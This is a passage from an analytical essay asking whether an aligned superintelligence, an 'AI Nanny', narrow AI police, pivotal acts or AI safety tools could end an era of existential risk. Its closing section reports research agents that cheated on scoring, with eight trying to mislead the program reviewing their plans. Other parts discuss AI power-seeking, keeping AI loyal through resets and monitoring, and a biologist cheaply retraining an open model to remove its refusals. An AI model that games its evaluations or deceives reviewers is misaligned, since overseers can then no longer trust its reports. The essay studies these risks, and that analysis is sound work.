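Thorstad's closest thing to a reply seems to be *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a separate paper about whether self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this prediction relies on implausible assumptions about growth. If he is right, a superintelligence that could protect humanity may be far off, and the time of perils could last too long for humanity to have much chance of surviving it. But his argument is about how fast superintelligence could arise, and one that took a century to build might protect the world just as well as one that took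 a year.

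## Testing what an aligned superintelligence would have to do

Thorstad leaves open whether a superintelligence could end the time of perils. Torres argues that nothing else could, in the book chapter and also, for general readers, in *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn’t Ready* (2019), an essay in the magazine Nautilus. Put together, the argument has four steps:

1. New technology gives individuals and small groups the power to kill on a scale that used to require an army.
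2. States therefore lose the ability to enforce the law and protect their citizens.
3. Mass surveillance cannot make up for this, because weakened states could not act on it or because someone would abuse it.
4. That leaves only a single world authority run by a friendly superintelligence.

### From drones to the end of civilization

"Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for a world in which almost anyone can attack almost anyone. Torres measures the trend toward such a world by the ratio of killers to killed. In an example Torres takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, three trucks could carry about ten million one-inch drones into New York, each with a gram or two of explosive. If a tenth of them hit a target, three people would have killed about a million.

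A million deaths is less than a thousandth of the 1.2 billion needed for civilizational devastation. Reaching that number would take 1,200 such attacks and about 12 billion drones, and governments would act after the first attack. Unlike drones, pathogens multiply, so Torres's first step supports a claim about the end of civilization only if a biological weapon, or some weapon nobody has thought of yet, works as well for small groups as drones might.

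AI could supply such weapons. *AI and cheap weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that AI may add most to insecurity through research that finds cheaper and deadlier means of destruction, and that some of this research may happen before any system is generally superintelligent. This makes the first step more plausible, but it is a problem for Torres's conclusion, because the research that leads to the guardian could also arm the people the guardian is supposed to stop.

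### Whether states grow too weak

Torres bases the second step on Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people give up some freedom to the state in return for security. If a stranger on another continent can attack anyone at any time, the state cannot provide that security. One example is a blackmailer in California who used malware to spy on women and girls. The FBI caught him, but he might have gone free if he had lived in a country that lacked the means or will to pursue him.

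This example shows a failure of cooperation between police forces, which an extradition treaty could fix, rather than a general decline of the state. New technology also strengthens states. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant*, another forum post, predicts that the American and Chinese governments will nationalize the first laboratories to build superintelligence, then use their lead to keep dangerous capabilities from everyone else. This is also a guess, but it is at least as plausible as the guess that states will decline.

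Torres makes two conflicting objections to surveillance. In the chapter, Torres argues that states are losing the power to enforce the law, so watching people more closely would not help. In the essay, Torres accepts Bostrom's point that cheap cameras and AI analysis may soon make universal surveillance affordable, but worries that officials or hackers would misuse it. But a state strong enough to become a tyranny could probably also arrest terrorists.

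The superintelligence has a different job in each version. In the chapter, it restores a lost power to enforce the law, under what Torres calls a "post-singularity social contract". In the essay, it is a "Philosopher King" that people can trust with everyone's data. The second job requires honesty more than vast intelligence, and human courts and auditors might do part of it.

Someone also has to build the guardian. If states become too weak to stop people from making pathogens at home, they are unlikely to be able to fund, secure and install a machine with authority over the whole world. So the guardian has to be built while states or companies are still strong, and Torres's argument works only if they do decline, but slowly enough for this to happen first.

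Torres calls the proposal "fantastical" but asks whether anyone has a better idea. The essay then lists ways the argument could be wrong. Somebody may think of a new solution, technology may empower individuals less than Torres expects, defense may stay ahead of offense, or climate change may bring civilization down first.

### Four kinds of protection

A superintelligence could protect the world in several ways, and they require very different amounts of power.

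An aligned superintelligence could invent defenses before the matching threats arrive, without ruling anyone, but the defenses would also have to be produced quickly. In the earlier example, a dangerous technology arrived 20 years before its antidote and carried a 3 percent risk each year, which gave civilization a 54 percent chance of getting through. If research takes ten of those years and a superintelligence finishes it at once, the ten years needed to build factories still leave only a 74 percent chance. Automated factories that were ready within a year would raise it to 97 percent. Some defenses are also dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, points out on Lawfare's podcast that a good missile shield designed by a superintelligence would undo mutual deterrence, because a country that would lose its ability to retaliate has reason to strike before its rival finishes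 the shield.

It could also detect and stop attacks everywhere. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) considers the extreme case in which one AI as capable as a human watches each person all the time. According to the paper, renting computing power roughly equal to a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching eight billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world produces. But the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. Another decade at those rates would bring the annual cost to between $117 trillion, roughly all of today's world output, and $2.3 trillion, about 2 percent of it. Cost may not be an obstacle for long, but the accuracy required is more daunting. In the earlier example with 30,000 capable people and a yearly risk of 0.3 percent, the AIs would have to stop all but one in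 300 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

An aligned superintelligence would also have to block misaligned AI. In the comments on *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post about whether existential risk will ever fade, one reader doubts that an aligned system could fend off misaligned ones 99.9 percent of the time, and puts the resulting extinction risk at 1 to 5 percent a century. Someone replying puts it nearer one in a million. The argument for the lower figure is that a rogue system is dangerous today because it would have room to grow explosively. Once aligned systems have taken up that room, perhaps with trillions of them for every human, a new rogue system would be vastly outnumbered.

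The standard of one in a thousand per century lies between these two guesses. At 1 to 5 percent, this danger alone would be 10 to 50 times the allowed risk, while at one in a million it would be negligible. The argument about numbers is convincing against a rogue that has to conquer the world, since conquest takes resources. It is weaker against one that aims only to destroy, because a single pathogen can do enormous harm without an army, and trillions of guards help only if they are watching the laboratory where it is made.

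Finally, a superintelligence could make treaties last. Countries break arms agreements partly because they cannot be sure that others are keeping them. One proposal in the same thread is for several states to build and inspect AI systems together, which would then enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman add that rivals who disagree about almost everything could design a system to pursue only their compromise, and give it the military strength to uphold it. This is the most attractive of the four because it does not require giving one ruler, however wise, control of the world, though rivals would still have to agree before either of them wins.

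### Shulman's seven reasons

Carl Shulman's list of reasons why existential risk should approach zero includes both these mechanisms and others that don't require a guardian. Comparing each reason with Toby Ord's risk estimates shows how much risk it would have to remove.

| Shulman's reason | Danger it mainly addresses | Ord's estimate for a century |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology protect against nature | Asteroids, volcanoes and similar risks | 1 in 10,000 |
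| Cheap detection, barriers and sterilization | Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Neutral countries can survive a nuclear winter | Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Local production can regrow after a disruption | Collapse after a disaster | No separate estimate |
| Space colonies | Disasters confined to one world | No separate estimate |
| Aligned AI blocks misaligned AI | Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Stable policy, enforced by AI police | War, terrorism and new weapons | Part of several estimates |

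Even if the five reasons that don't involve AI removed all the risk from nature, pandemics, nuclear war and environmental damage, Ord's figures for unaligned AI, unforeseen dangers and other human-made risks would still add up to about 15 percent a century. If aligned AI then dealt with every misaligned system, about 5 percent would remain, some fifty times the allowance. About three fifths of that 5 percent comes from unforeseen dangers, for which nobody can design a sensor or a shelter in advance. The rest comes from a mixed group that includes nanotechnology and permanent dystopias. The last item on Shulman's list, a stable world order that can suppress new dangers as they appear, would have to deal with this remaining risk. That item is the list's best support for Torres, though Shulman does not say that the order must be a superintelligence.

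Shulman expects the world to end up in a stable state because it will keep "bouncing around until it does". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reason that if there is some fixed chance each year of entering a state that the world never leaves, it will eventually enter one. But extinction is also such a state. If s is the yearly chance of reaching lasting safety and h the yearly chance of catastrophe, and both are small and constant, the chance that safety comes first is s/(s + h). If s is 0.2 percent and h is 0.08 percent, that chance is 71 percent. Adding a 0.12 percent yearly chance of a permanent tyranny lowers it to 50 percent.

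So the argument shows that things will settle, but not whether the outcome will be good. Shulman thinks a robustly safe state is more than 50 percent likely. That seems a reasonable guess for someone who believes safe states are easier to reach than ruinous ones, but he doesn't calculate it. His estimate also covers all seven reasons together, rather than a guardian alone.

### How an institution could last a million years

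The standard set earlier requires about 100,000 years of low risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution could pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it were run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. They don't claim that anyone is likely to build such an institution.

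They start with the reasons governments have fallen: outsiders invaded, leaders died and their successors wanted different things, new technology changed what people believed, or soldiers and citizens rebelled. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. A world government staffed by loyal AI systems would have no foreign enemies, its officials would not age, and its army would not change sides.

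Such an institution would need to preserve its purpose exactly. Written laws do this badly because they don't cover questions their drafters never considered. The institution could instead store a whole mind, either an AI that understands the goal in depth or a digital copy of a human brain, and run it to judge hard cases. Keeping several copies would protect it from damage. If each copy has a 1 percent chance of corruption and the errors are independent, a majority will be corrupted 0.03 percent of the time with three copies and 0.001 percent with five. Spreading the copies around the world would protect them against anything short of a global disaster.

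Preserving a goal is easier than keeping an AI loyal to it, because an AI that acts in the world has to learn, and learning might change its aims. Under the remedies in the report, the institution would often reset its AI systems to a state it had already tested. For a major decision, it would start several fresh copies and give them the facts in different orders to see if they agreed. Copies that had learned little would supervise copies that had learned a lot. If some argument reliably made the systems disloyal, the institution could keep them from encountering it. In the extreme case, it could stop philosophy and technological progress altogether.

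Keeping many copies protects against random damage, but it doesn't solve this problem in the same way, because copies of one mind share its blind spots and an argument that misleads one may mislead them all. In their report, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call the storage of goals and the defense of a dominant institution solid, and are less certain about alignment and drift. They are most confident about stability lasting a few million years on Earth, because a civilization could achieve that by stagnating. Earlier, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky had called his own case for such stability "pretty hand-wavy" and linked to informal notes by Riedel. The later report is a great improvement, but it is still about machines that nobody has built.

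The report assumes that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance, which makes it a singleton from the start, and that its staff need only be about as intelligent as humans. If the report is right, the protection Torres's supersingleton provides would last because it is a single authority whose workers never die or defect. Superintelligence may not be needed to make the protection last.

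### What the premises multiply to

Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities, a think tank, breaks the hope for a guardian into premises. It is about a larger claim, that preventing existential catastrophe is overwhelmingly valuable because aligned AI will end the danger and open up a vast, good future. Bernard finds 18 premises that this may need. Five of them concern whether the danger ends:

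- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also eliminates the risk from misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No bad actor ever controls an AI that does what its controller wants.
- No unknown danger destroys humanity first.

There is reasonable doubt about whether an aligned superintelligence could meet each requirement. Supervolcanic eruptions and gamma-ray bursts may be beyond any machine's power to prevent, and wars between great powers may be even harder to prevent. Developers may also have to give up some capability to keep a system safe, which would make it less able to protect people. By definition, nobody can say much about the unknown dangers.

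In a footnote, Bernard works out what follows if all 18 premises are necessary, independent and equally likely. The table extends that calculation to the five premises about safety.

| Probability of each premise | All five about safety | All 18 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 3 percent | 0.0004 percent |
| 75 percent | 24 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 percent | 15 percent |
| 95 percent | 77 percent | 40 percent |

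The middle column is the relevant one for Torres, because the last column includes premises about animal welfare, population ethics and how much future lives count. Someone who gives each premise in the middle column a 75 percent chance should give all of them being true only about a one in four chance. This assumes that somebody has already built an aligned system. If that also has a 75 percent chance, the total falls to 18 percent.

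Bernard warns against taking such multiplied probabilities literally. The premises are correlated, since an AI that can prevent pandemics and wars can probably stop a misaligned rival too. Suppose the premise about capability has a 75 percent chance of being true and, if it is true, each of the other four has a 90 percent chance. The chance that all five are true is then 49 percent, twice what it would be if the premises were independent. People can also make almost any claim look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises and doubting each a little, an error known as the multiple stage fallacy.

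The same analysis would make every rival proposal look less likely to succeed too. A plan based on treaties and vaccines also needs its treaties to hold, its vaccines to work and no unknown danger to strike, so a modest probability of success for the guardian is no reason to prefer another plan. It does count against the claim that only the guardian can end the peril, because someone who gives it one chance in four has good reason to keep working on the alternatives.

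### If alignment fails

The most familiar objection is that trying to build a guardian may produce a hostile superintelligence, since nobody yet knows how to align one reliably. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) goes further and calls a universally moral AI an ill-defined goal, because human morality is plural and depends on context. On this view, a malicious machine is a lesser danger than one that amplifies human power and contradictions so quickly that institutions lose the slack that has let them survive their mistakes.

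A defender can answer that a guardian doesn't need a complete theory of morality. A system that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction only has to recognize egregious violations and otherwise leave people alone. It could decide borderline cases differently than its designers would have without doing much harm. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make this point and add that a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods to check its AI, since no competitor would force it to hurry.

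That second advantage comes only after the institution is dominant. Before that, its builders may be racing against others and would then be tempted to skip the expensive checks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly argues that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems that rapid AI progress creates, but that others will arrive before it does.

### Several superintelligences

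Torres's guardian has no rivals. However, RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the United States and China will intensify as AGI comes closer, which makes two or more superintelligences likely. Even if each were perfectly aligned with its own government, the governments could still go to war, with better weapons than before.

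The risk of war would grow faster than the number of rival powers. A commenter on *The discount rate is not zero* observes that a world might tolerate the risk from two nuclear rivals but need far heavier policing in a cold war among twenty. Twenty rivals form 190 pairs, so if every pair carried the same small risk of war, the total risk would be nearly 190 times that of a single pair.

The natural reply is that two governments that both fear losing might build an enforcer together rather than fight, and superintelligent advisers could help them verify that it has no hidden loyalties. The two governments might also keep others from joining the race, as the United States and the Soviet Union both worked to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. That would reduce the danger from small groups but not the danger of war between the two. If one government wins outright, it has no rival left to fight,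 but the outcome then depends entirely on how that government uses its power.

### Dangerous knowledge

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that an aligned system is not necessarily safe. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence gives to whoever uses it, and that this danger is the same whether or not the machine obeys people.

Nielsen begins by observing that deep knowledge is useful for both good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to modern materials, computer chips and much of molecular biology, but it also helped lead to nuclear weapons, and nobody could have gained those benefits without coming close to the weapons. A machine that understands nature far better than humans do will also come across what Nielsen calls "recipes for ruin", meaning cheap, easy ways to kill most of humanity, if any exist. Scientists have already made dangerous discoveries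 by accident, including a mousepox virus in the 2000s that killed every mouse vaccinated against the disease.

Nielsen argues that even if an aligned system refused to share such a recipe, its refusals would be easy to remove. The biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to be far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic virus. Militaries and idealistic programmers will also want unrestricted systems. These are easier to build because understanding reality is a clear target for a machine, while refusing dangerous requests depends on rules that people have to agree on and keep revising. A world in which every system behaves well is therefore unstable.

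Nielsen also thinks alignment research hastens the problem. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, began as safety research. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that success helped start the present race. He compares people who work only on alignment to an aspiring Olympic swimmer who trains only his arms, which helps up to a point, after which the extra muscle slows him down.

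This is a persuasive criticism of alignment on its own, but it is less persuasive against Torres, since a singleton could keep its discoveries secret and prevent anyone else from building a machine that would repeat them. Nielsen acknowledges this possibility when he writes that others will build superintelligence too unless the organization with the first aligned one rises to "totalitarian dominance". He and Torres therefore largely agree about what a guardian would require, but disagree about whether that is desirable. Nielsen would rather build up governance and defenses outside the AI companies, though he answers "I wish I knew" when asked exactly what to do instead.

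### Attacks with no defense

Intelligence may not be able to find a defense against every weapon. Bostrom allows that offense may keep its advantage even at technological maturity. If it does, a superintelligence couldn't solve the problem by inventing better defenses, because there would be none left to invent.

An aligned superintelligence could still prevent attacks that nobody can survive by making sure that nobody gets the means to carry them out. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* argues that this is the only realistic way to handle such weapons. Bernard doubts that people would accept the monitoring it requires. So if offense has the advantage over defense, a guardian is more necessary but also more intrusive, and a superintelligence that designs vaccines and governs nobody would not be enough.

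Settling other stars makes prevention harder. A guardian on Earth would learn of a plot in a system ten light years away ten years late, so each system would need its own copy. As long as disasters stay local, having many systems protects humanity. But if an attack can travel between stars and nothing stops it, one failure anywhere endangers everyone. With a thousand settled systems, keeping the total risk at one in a thousand per century would require each local guardian to fail no more than once in a hundred million years on average.

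Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman would have the institution control who leaves its territory, or settle all reachable space with its own loyal systems first. They concede that this plan does not cover alien civilizations, which might be as strong as humanity or stronger when the two meet. The best models they know of put first contact billions of years away, so it is irrelevant to a standard of 100,000 years.

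### Whoever controls the guardian

Dictators have always needed soldiers who will shoot and officials who will collect taxes, and they fall when enough of these people refuse. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would need neither. The features that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on to make a good institution permanent would also preserve a bad one. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) explores a case in which even human-level AI concentrates the world economy in a few hands and breaks democratic institutions, though Carvalho considers this an unlikely but extreme outcome.

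A permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, so its risk can be compared directly with the risks the guardian is supposed to remove. Ord's separate estimates for existential risks other than AI add up to about 9 percent a century. A guardian that had a 10 percent chance of coming under a tyrant's control, and otherwise worked perfectly, would be a worse bet than no guardian over the first century but a better one over several centuries.

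One reply is to make the guardian permanent unless people change it through one of a few approved processes, such as a democratic vote. That protects people from a tyrant but again raises the question of how long the safety would last. If voters had a 1 percent chance each century of recklessly abolishing the guardian, it would survive for 10,000 years on average, a tenth of what the standard requires.

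A narrower guardian might avoid this dilemma. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would mainly need to control weapons and unauthorized space travel, and probably would not need to police ideas. People could then permanently fix a short list of prohibitions and leave all other politics to ordinary governments, which voters could still replace. Future generations are unlikely to resent a ban on engineered plagues. But the enforcer would still need overwhelming force, and everyone would have to trust that whoever wrote its instructions had not added any to benefit themselves.

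### Whether superintelligence passes the test

An aligned superintelligence without a monopoly doesn't pass the test. It might make the world richer and its hospitals better, but rivals could still fight, other developers could still build systems without its restraints, and dangerous discoveries would still spread. One that rules alone and stays loyal could plausibly make the 180-fold cut in risk and hold it for 100,000 years, and Torres is right that this would end the danger. No other proposal examined so far includes as detailed an account of how protection could last that long.

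Experience could not show in time whether an actual machine would behave this way. To be 95 percent confident from its record alone that a guardian fails less than once in 100,000 years, people would have to watch it work without failure for about 300,000 years. They could instead run 300,000 copies in simulation for a year, but the copies would face only situations that the testers had thought of. The decision to hand over power would therefore rest on understanding how the system works inside, better than anyone has yet understood any mind, human or artificial.

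## Testing whether a more limited AI could protect the world

A superintelligent AI might protect the world from dangerous technology, but trying to build one could itself destroy the world. Several writers have therefore looked for an AI that is strong enough to protect people but too weak or too narrow to threaten them. Such an AI can exist only if protecting the world takes less ability than overpowering the people in charge of the AI. The lasting institution that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe offers some hope, because its AI workers need not be more intelligent than humans. But those workers would also command the strongest army on Earth, so limiting their intelligence would not by itself make them harmless.

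### A nanny for two centuries

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, proposed a temporary guardian. He wants to delay the "Singularity", a runaway growth of machine intelligence, until people know how to make it turn out well. His "AI Nanny" would have access to surveillance systems all over the world and command a huge force of robots, along with robot factories and self-driving cars. Its designers would give it a fixed set of goals, roughly as follows:

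- Keep these goals, and do not rapidly increase your own intelligence.
- Help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity.
- Prevent any technology that would threaten your ability to do your job.
- Avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance.
- Listen to thoughtful people who believe you have misunderstood your goals.
- Hand over control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

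Goertzel's premises about the spread of destructive power are close to Torres's. He also assumes that nobody can halt technology, that a Nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely launch a Singularity, and that restricting new technology for a very long time is undesirable.

Toby Ord's figures imply a 31 percent chance of existential catastrophe over two centuries, or 14 percent without AI. A Nanny that worked perfectly would remove that risk, so it is worth building only if the chance that it goes fatally wrong is smaller. People might not need the full 200 years, since about forty years of safety research were enough to make a launch worthwhile in the earlier example.

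Two of the goals conflict, however. The Nanny has to suppress technologies that threaten its control, yet hand that control to a more intelligent AI, which somebody must first build and test. If the Nanny is strict, people can't do the experiments that would teach them to build a safe successor, but if it is lenient, one of those experiments could go wrong. The later journal version, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also considers a Nanny that holds off the Singularity forever. That avoids the handover, but such a Nanny would have to stay loyal for as long as Torres's guardian would.

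It is also unclear what makes the Nanny limited. Goertzel suggests that it might be as far above humans as humans are above apes, which most people would call superintelligence. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, *Intelligence Explosion* (Muehlhauser and Salamon, 2012) suggested that making one safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly superintelligence. Goertzel answers a similar complaint by saying that the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals intact while it rewrites itself to become far more intelligent, and that the Nanny would not rewrite itself this way.

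That removes one problem, but the Nanny would still have to predict what most of humanity would oppose and recognize when it had misread its instructions, and these are central problems of alignment. Goertzel concedes that it might misinterpret even the instruction to consider that it is misinterpreting something. He thinks it would not become a dictator, because corruption by power is a fact about human psychology, but an AI could seek power without being corrupt, since more power would help it achieve almost any goal, including abolishing disease.

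### Police without general intelligence

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin considers Goertzel's Nanny superintelligent and looks for something simpler. He sees a central contradiction in AI safety. People should not build artificial general intelligence, because they cannot prove it is safe, but they need powerful AI to stop others from building it and to prevent other catastrophes. He proposes using narrow AI, which draws its power from large amounts of data and other resources instead of general intelligence. One of his examples is the machine Alan Turing built to break the German Enigma cipher. It could do only one thing, but it gave the Allies a great advantage.

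The plan has two steps. First, the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, probably the US or China, uses narrow AI to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to take control of the world. For example, the service might locate all of a rival's nuclear weapons and plant software in the systems that launch them. The rival would then have to accept inspections, perhaps after a demonstration that it could be disarmed. Turchin thinks such a lead might last no more than a year. Second, within that time, the superpower would set up a worldwide AI police force to find and stop anyone preparing to build a dangerous AI or commit mass murder.

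Turchin calls this "dangerous but realistic". The first step would create a "safe first strike", which Bostrom lists as one way a world can be vulnerable, and a rival who saw it coming would have reason to attack first. Narrow AI may be too limited to seize power for itself, but its owners could still use it to seize power.

The second step may also take more than narrow intelligence. Suppose the police are looking for 8,000 people willing to destroy civilization, Bostrom's rough guess at their number. A system that flagged 99 percent of them and wrongly flagged only one in a thousand other people would produce eight million false suspects, about a thousand for every real one. Telling them apart requires understanding why a suspect is buying certain chemicals or training a large model, which takes either a great many human investigators or an AI that understands people and science fairly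 generally. A system that relies on patterns in past data would also have trouble with dangers nobody has foreseen, which make up a large part of Ord's estimate.

### One decisive act

Another way to limit an AI is to give it a single task. In 2017, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI alignment, recommended that developers aim for a "minimal aligned AGI" with just enough ability to end the "acute risk period", the time during which someone could cause a catastrophe with advanced AI. Some readers took "minimal" to mean doing as little alignment work as possible, so MIRI explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the word referred to the system's capabilities. MIRI was describing the scenario that would surprise it least if things went well, and was not planning to build the system itself.

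A stock example of a limited task is to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells and put them on a plate. The task involves no difficult ethics, and people can check when it is done. But nobody knows how to copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI would need extraordinary skill in biology and engineering, and would have to use it without doing anything else of consequence. According to MIRI (2017), this is hard partly because an AI may consist of many subprocesses with different goals, so its designers have to limit how new ones arise.

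People in this field call a single act large enough to change humanity's course a "pivotal act". In the usual example, the first team with an aligned AGI shuts down all other AGI projects by force. Doing this once would not be enough, because people would still know how to build AGI. If rebuilding took ten years, keeping the world safe for 100,000 years would require 10,000 such acts. The act would therefore have to set up a permanent way to watch for new projects, which would start to resemble Goertzel's Nanny. Shutting down AGI projects would also leave the other risks in place, which total 7.4 percent a century by Ord's figures, though people would have more time to deal with them.

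The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that the case for such an act is flawed and that even intending one damages the institutions that adopt the idea. This is plausible, because a company known to be planning to disable its competitors gives them, and every government, a reason to spy on it, race against it or attack it. The company may then finish its AI sooner and test it less than it would have without the plan.

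In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch suggests that many people and institutions could bring about the same change through many acts. For example, companies could show governments what their systems can do, and the governments could then regulate all the companies. He accepts that coordinating so many actors takes more effort, but thinks it may be more practical and carry less extreme risks.

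A reader's summary of the debate under Critch's post suggests that Critch and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, disagree more about politics than about technology. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can reach such an outcome using only measures the public and politicians now consider acceptable. *Pivotal acts means something specific*, a reply in defense of decisive acts, dismisses the objection that no such act has ever happened, since AGI has no precedent either. That is fair, but the lack of precedent also means that nobody has evidence that one team could carry out such an act safely.

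What counts as politically acceptable can change, which supports Critch's argument. After ChatGPT's release, MIRI itself made policy one of its main objectives because, according to its later strategy statement, governments now seemed more likely to regulate dangerous AI.

### Powerful tools instead of a guardian

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes doing without a guardian AI. He divides AGI into three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). He thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of all three, and that an AI lacking any one of them can remain a tool.

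| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bot that bids in auctions | High | Low | Low |
| Small language model | Low | High | Low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | Low | Low | High |
| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Personal assistant with limited skills | High | High | Low |
| "Oracle" that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| AGI | High | High | High |

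Aguirre considers the first three the least problematic, and thinks systems with two of the properties will take major effort to manage. He expects tools to provide almost everything people want from AI. AlphaFold, a system for scientific prediction, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into the language model GPT-4. Engineers could also combine several tools into a general, highly capable system while people follow what each part does. If a tool acts on its own, Aguirre wants its makers to state the probability that it will fail and justify that number. Ideally they would do so with a mathematical proof, for instance that a person can always switch the tool off, but so far engineers can prove such things only about quite short programs.

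He does not promise that this would be safe. He gives "a clear...maybe" on whether people could manage such tools if they were about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025. He would regulate an expert virology system more strictly, even if it were narrow and passive. He concedes that pushing one of the three properties very hard tends to raise the others, and that it may be hard to build an extremely capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

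The tools would not stop anyone from building an AGI, either. Aguirre relies on legal liability and limits on computing power for that, and he expects the computing limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper. He leaves open whether humanity should build something more powerful once it understands the science well enough. His proposal is therefore a way to limit the danger while people decide, and it depends on governments to enforce it.

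### Putting AI to work on safety

If people are going to build AI tools anyway, they can build the protective ones first. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) recommends speeding up three kinds. The first would help people anticipate and understand dangers. For example, an assistant could help a leader understand a fast-moving crisis in time to avoid a catastrophic decision. The second would help groups cooperate, for example by automating negotiations between AI companies or countries. The third would target particular risks by automating AI safety research or improving information security.

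Getting such tools a few years early helps only moderately. In the earlier example of a 20-year wait for an antidote, getting it five years sooner raised the chance of survival by nine percentage points. Some of the tools could also help aggressors, who can use an assistant to make sense of a crisis just as peacemakers can.

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith concentrates on AI safety research and describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help to build more capable AI systems. In the other, safe AI systems help people make the next, more capable systems safe. Carlsmith wants people to use the second loop to outpace or restrain the first. If AI speeds up work on capabilities and safety research gets no comparable help, he expects disaster unless the safety problem is fairly easy or people greatly slow capabilities development.

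The plan depends on what Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI can contribute a lot to safety but cannot yet overpower people. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* points out that treating ability as a single quantity oversimplifies it, and that an AI's safety depends on much besides its ability. This could widen the sweet spot, because a system that is brilliant at checking proofs but has no internet access might be very useful and not very dangerous. It could also narrow the sweet spot, because an AI that is mediocre at research might be excellent at breaking into computers.

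### What automated researchers have achieved

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI can do part of this work. They had AI agents correct ten kinds of misbehavior in other AI models, including deception, power seeking, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

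For each failure, five agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a training method, wrote it up and used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the model on three to five tests of the failure and combined the improvements into one score, which was zero unless the model improved on every test. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, and did not let the agents use methods that copied a stronger model's behavior.

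For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. This comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

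In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This is close to the second of Carlsmith's loops. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent.

In two comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score. The better result shrank the gap by a factor of 1.4, whereas ending the time of perils requires a 180-fold cut in risk. A test score is not a probability of catastrophe, but the comparison gives a rough idea of how much more reduction would be needed. The agents also worked on known faults for which humans had already chosen tests. The results show that AI can speed up some safety research,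 but they are no evidence that it could stop a pandemic, a war or another developer's dangerous AI.

### Whether anyone can check the work

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, even with clear scores to aim for. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score better by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that reviewed their plans. None of the reported results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a more determined agent might manipulate the tests.

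Much alignment research has no score to measure its success. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI helps to align the next. The paper concentrates on the possibility that the research looks convincing but contains serious errors that neither humans nor AIs notice, rather than on sabotage by an AI or a failure that the researchers recognize. People would then trust a misaligned system because of the flawed research. If each handover from one generation to the next had a 5 percent chance of such an error, the chance of getting through ten handovers without one would be about 60 percent. The chance could be lower, since a flawed system would help check its successor.

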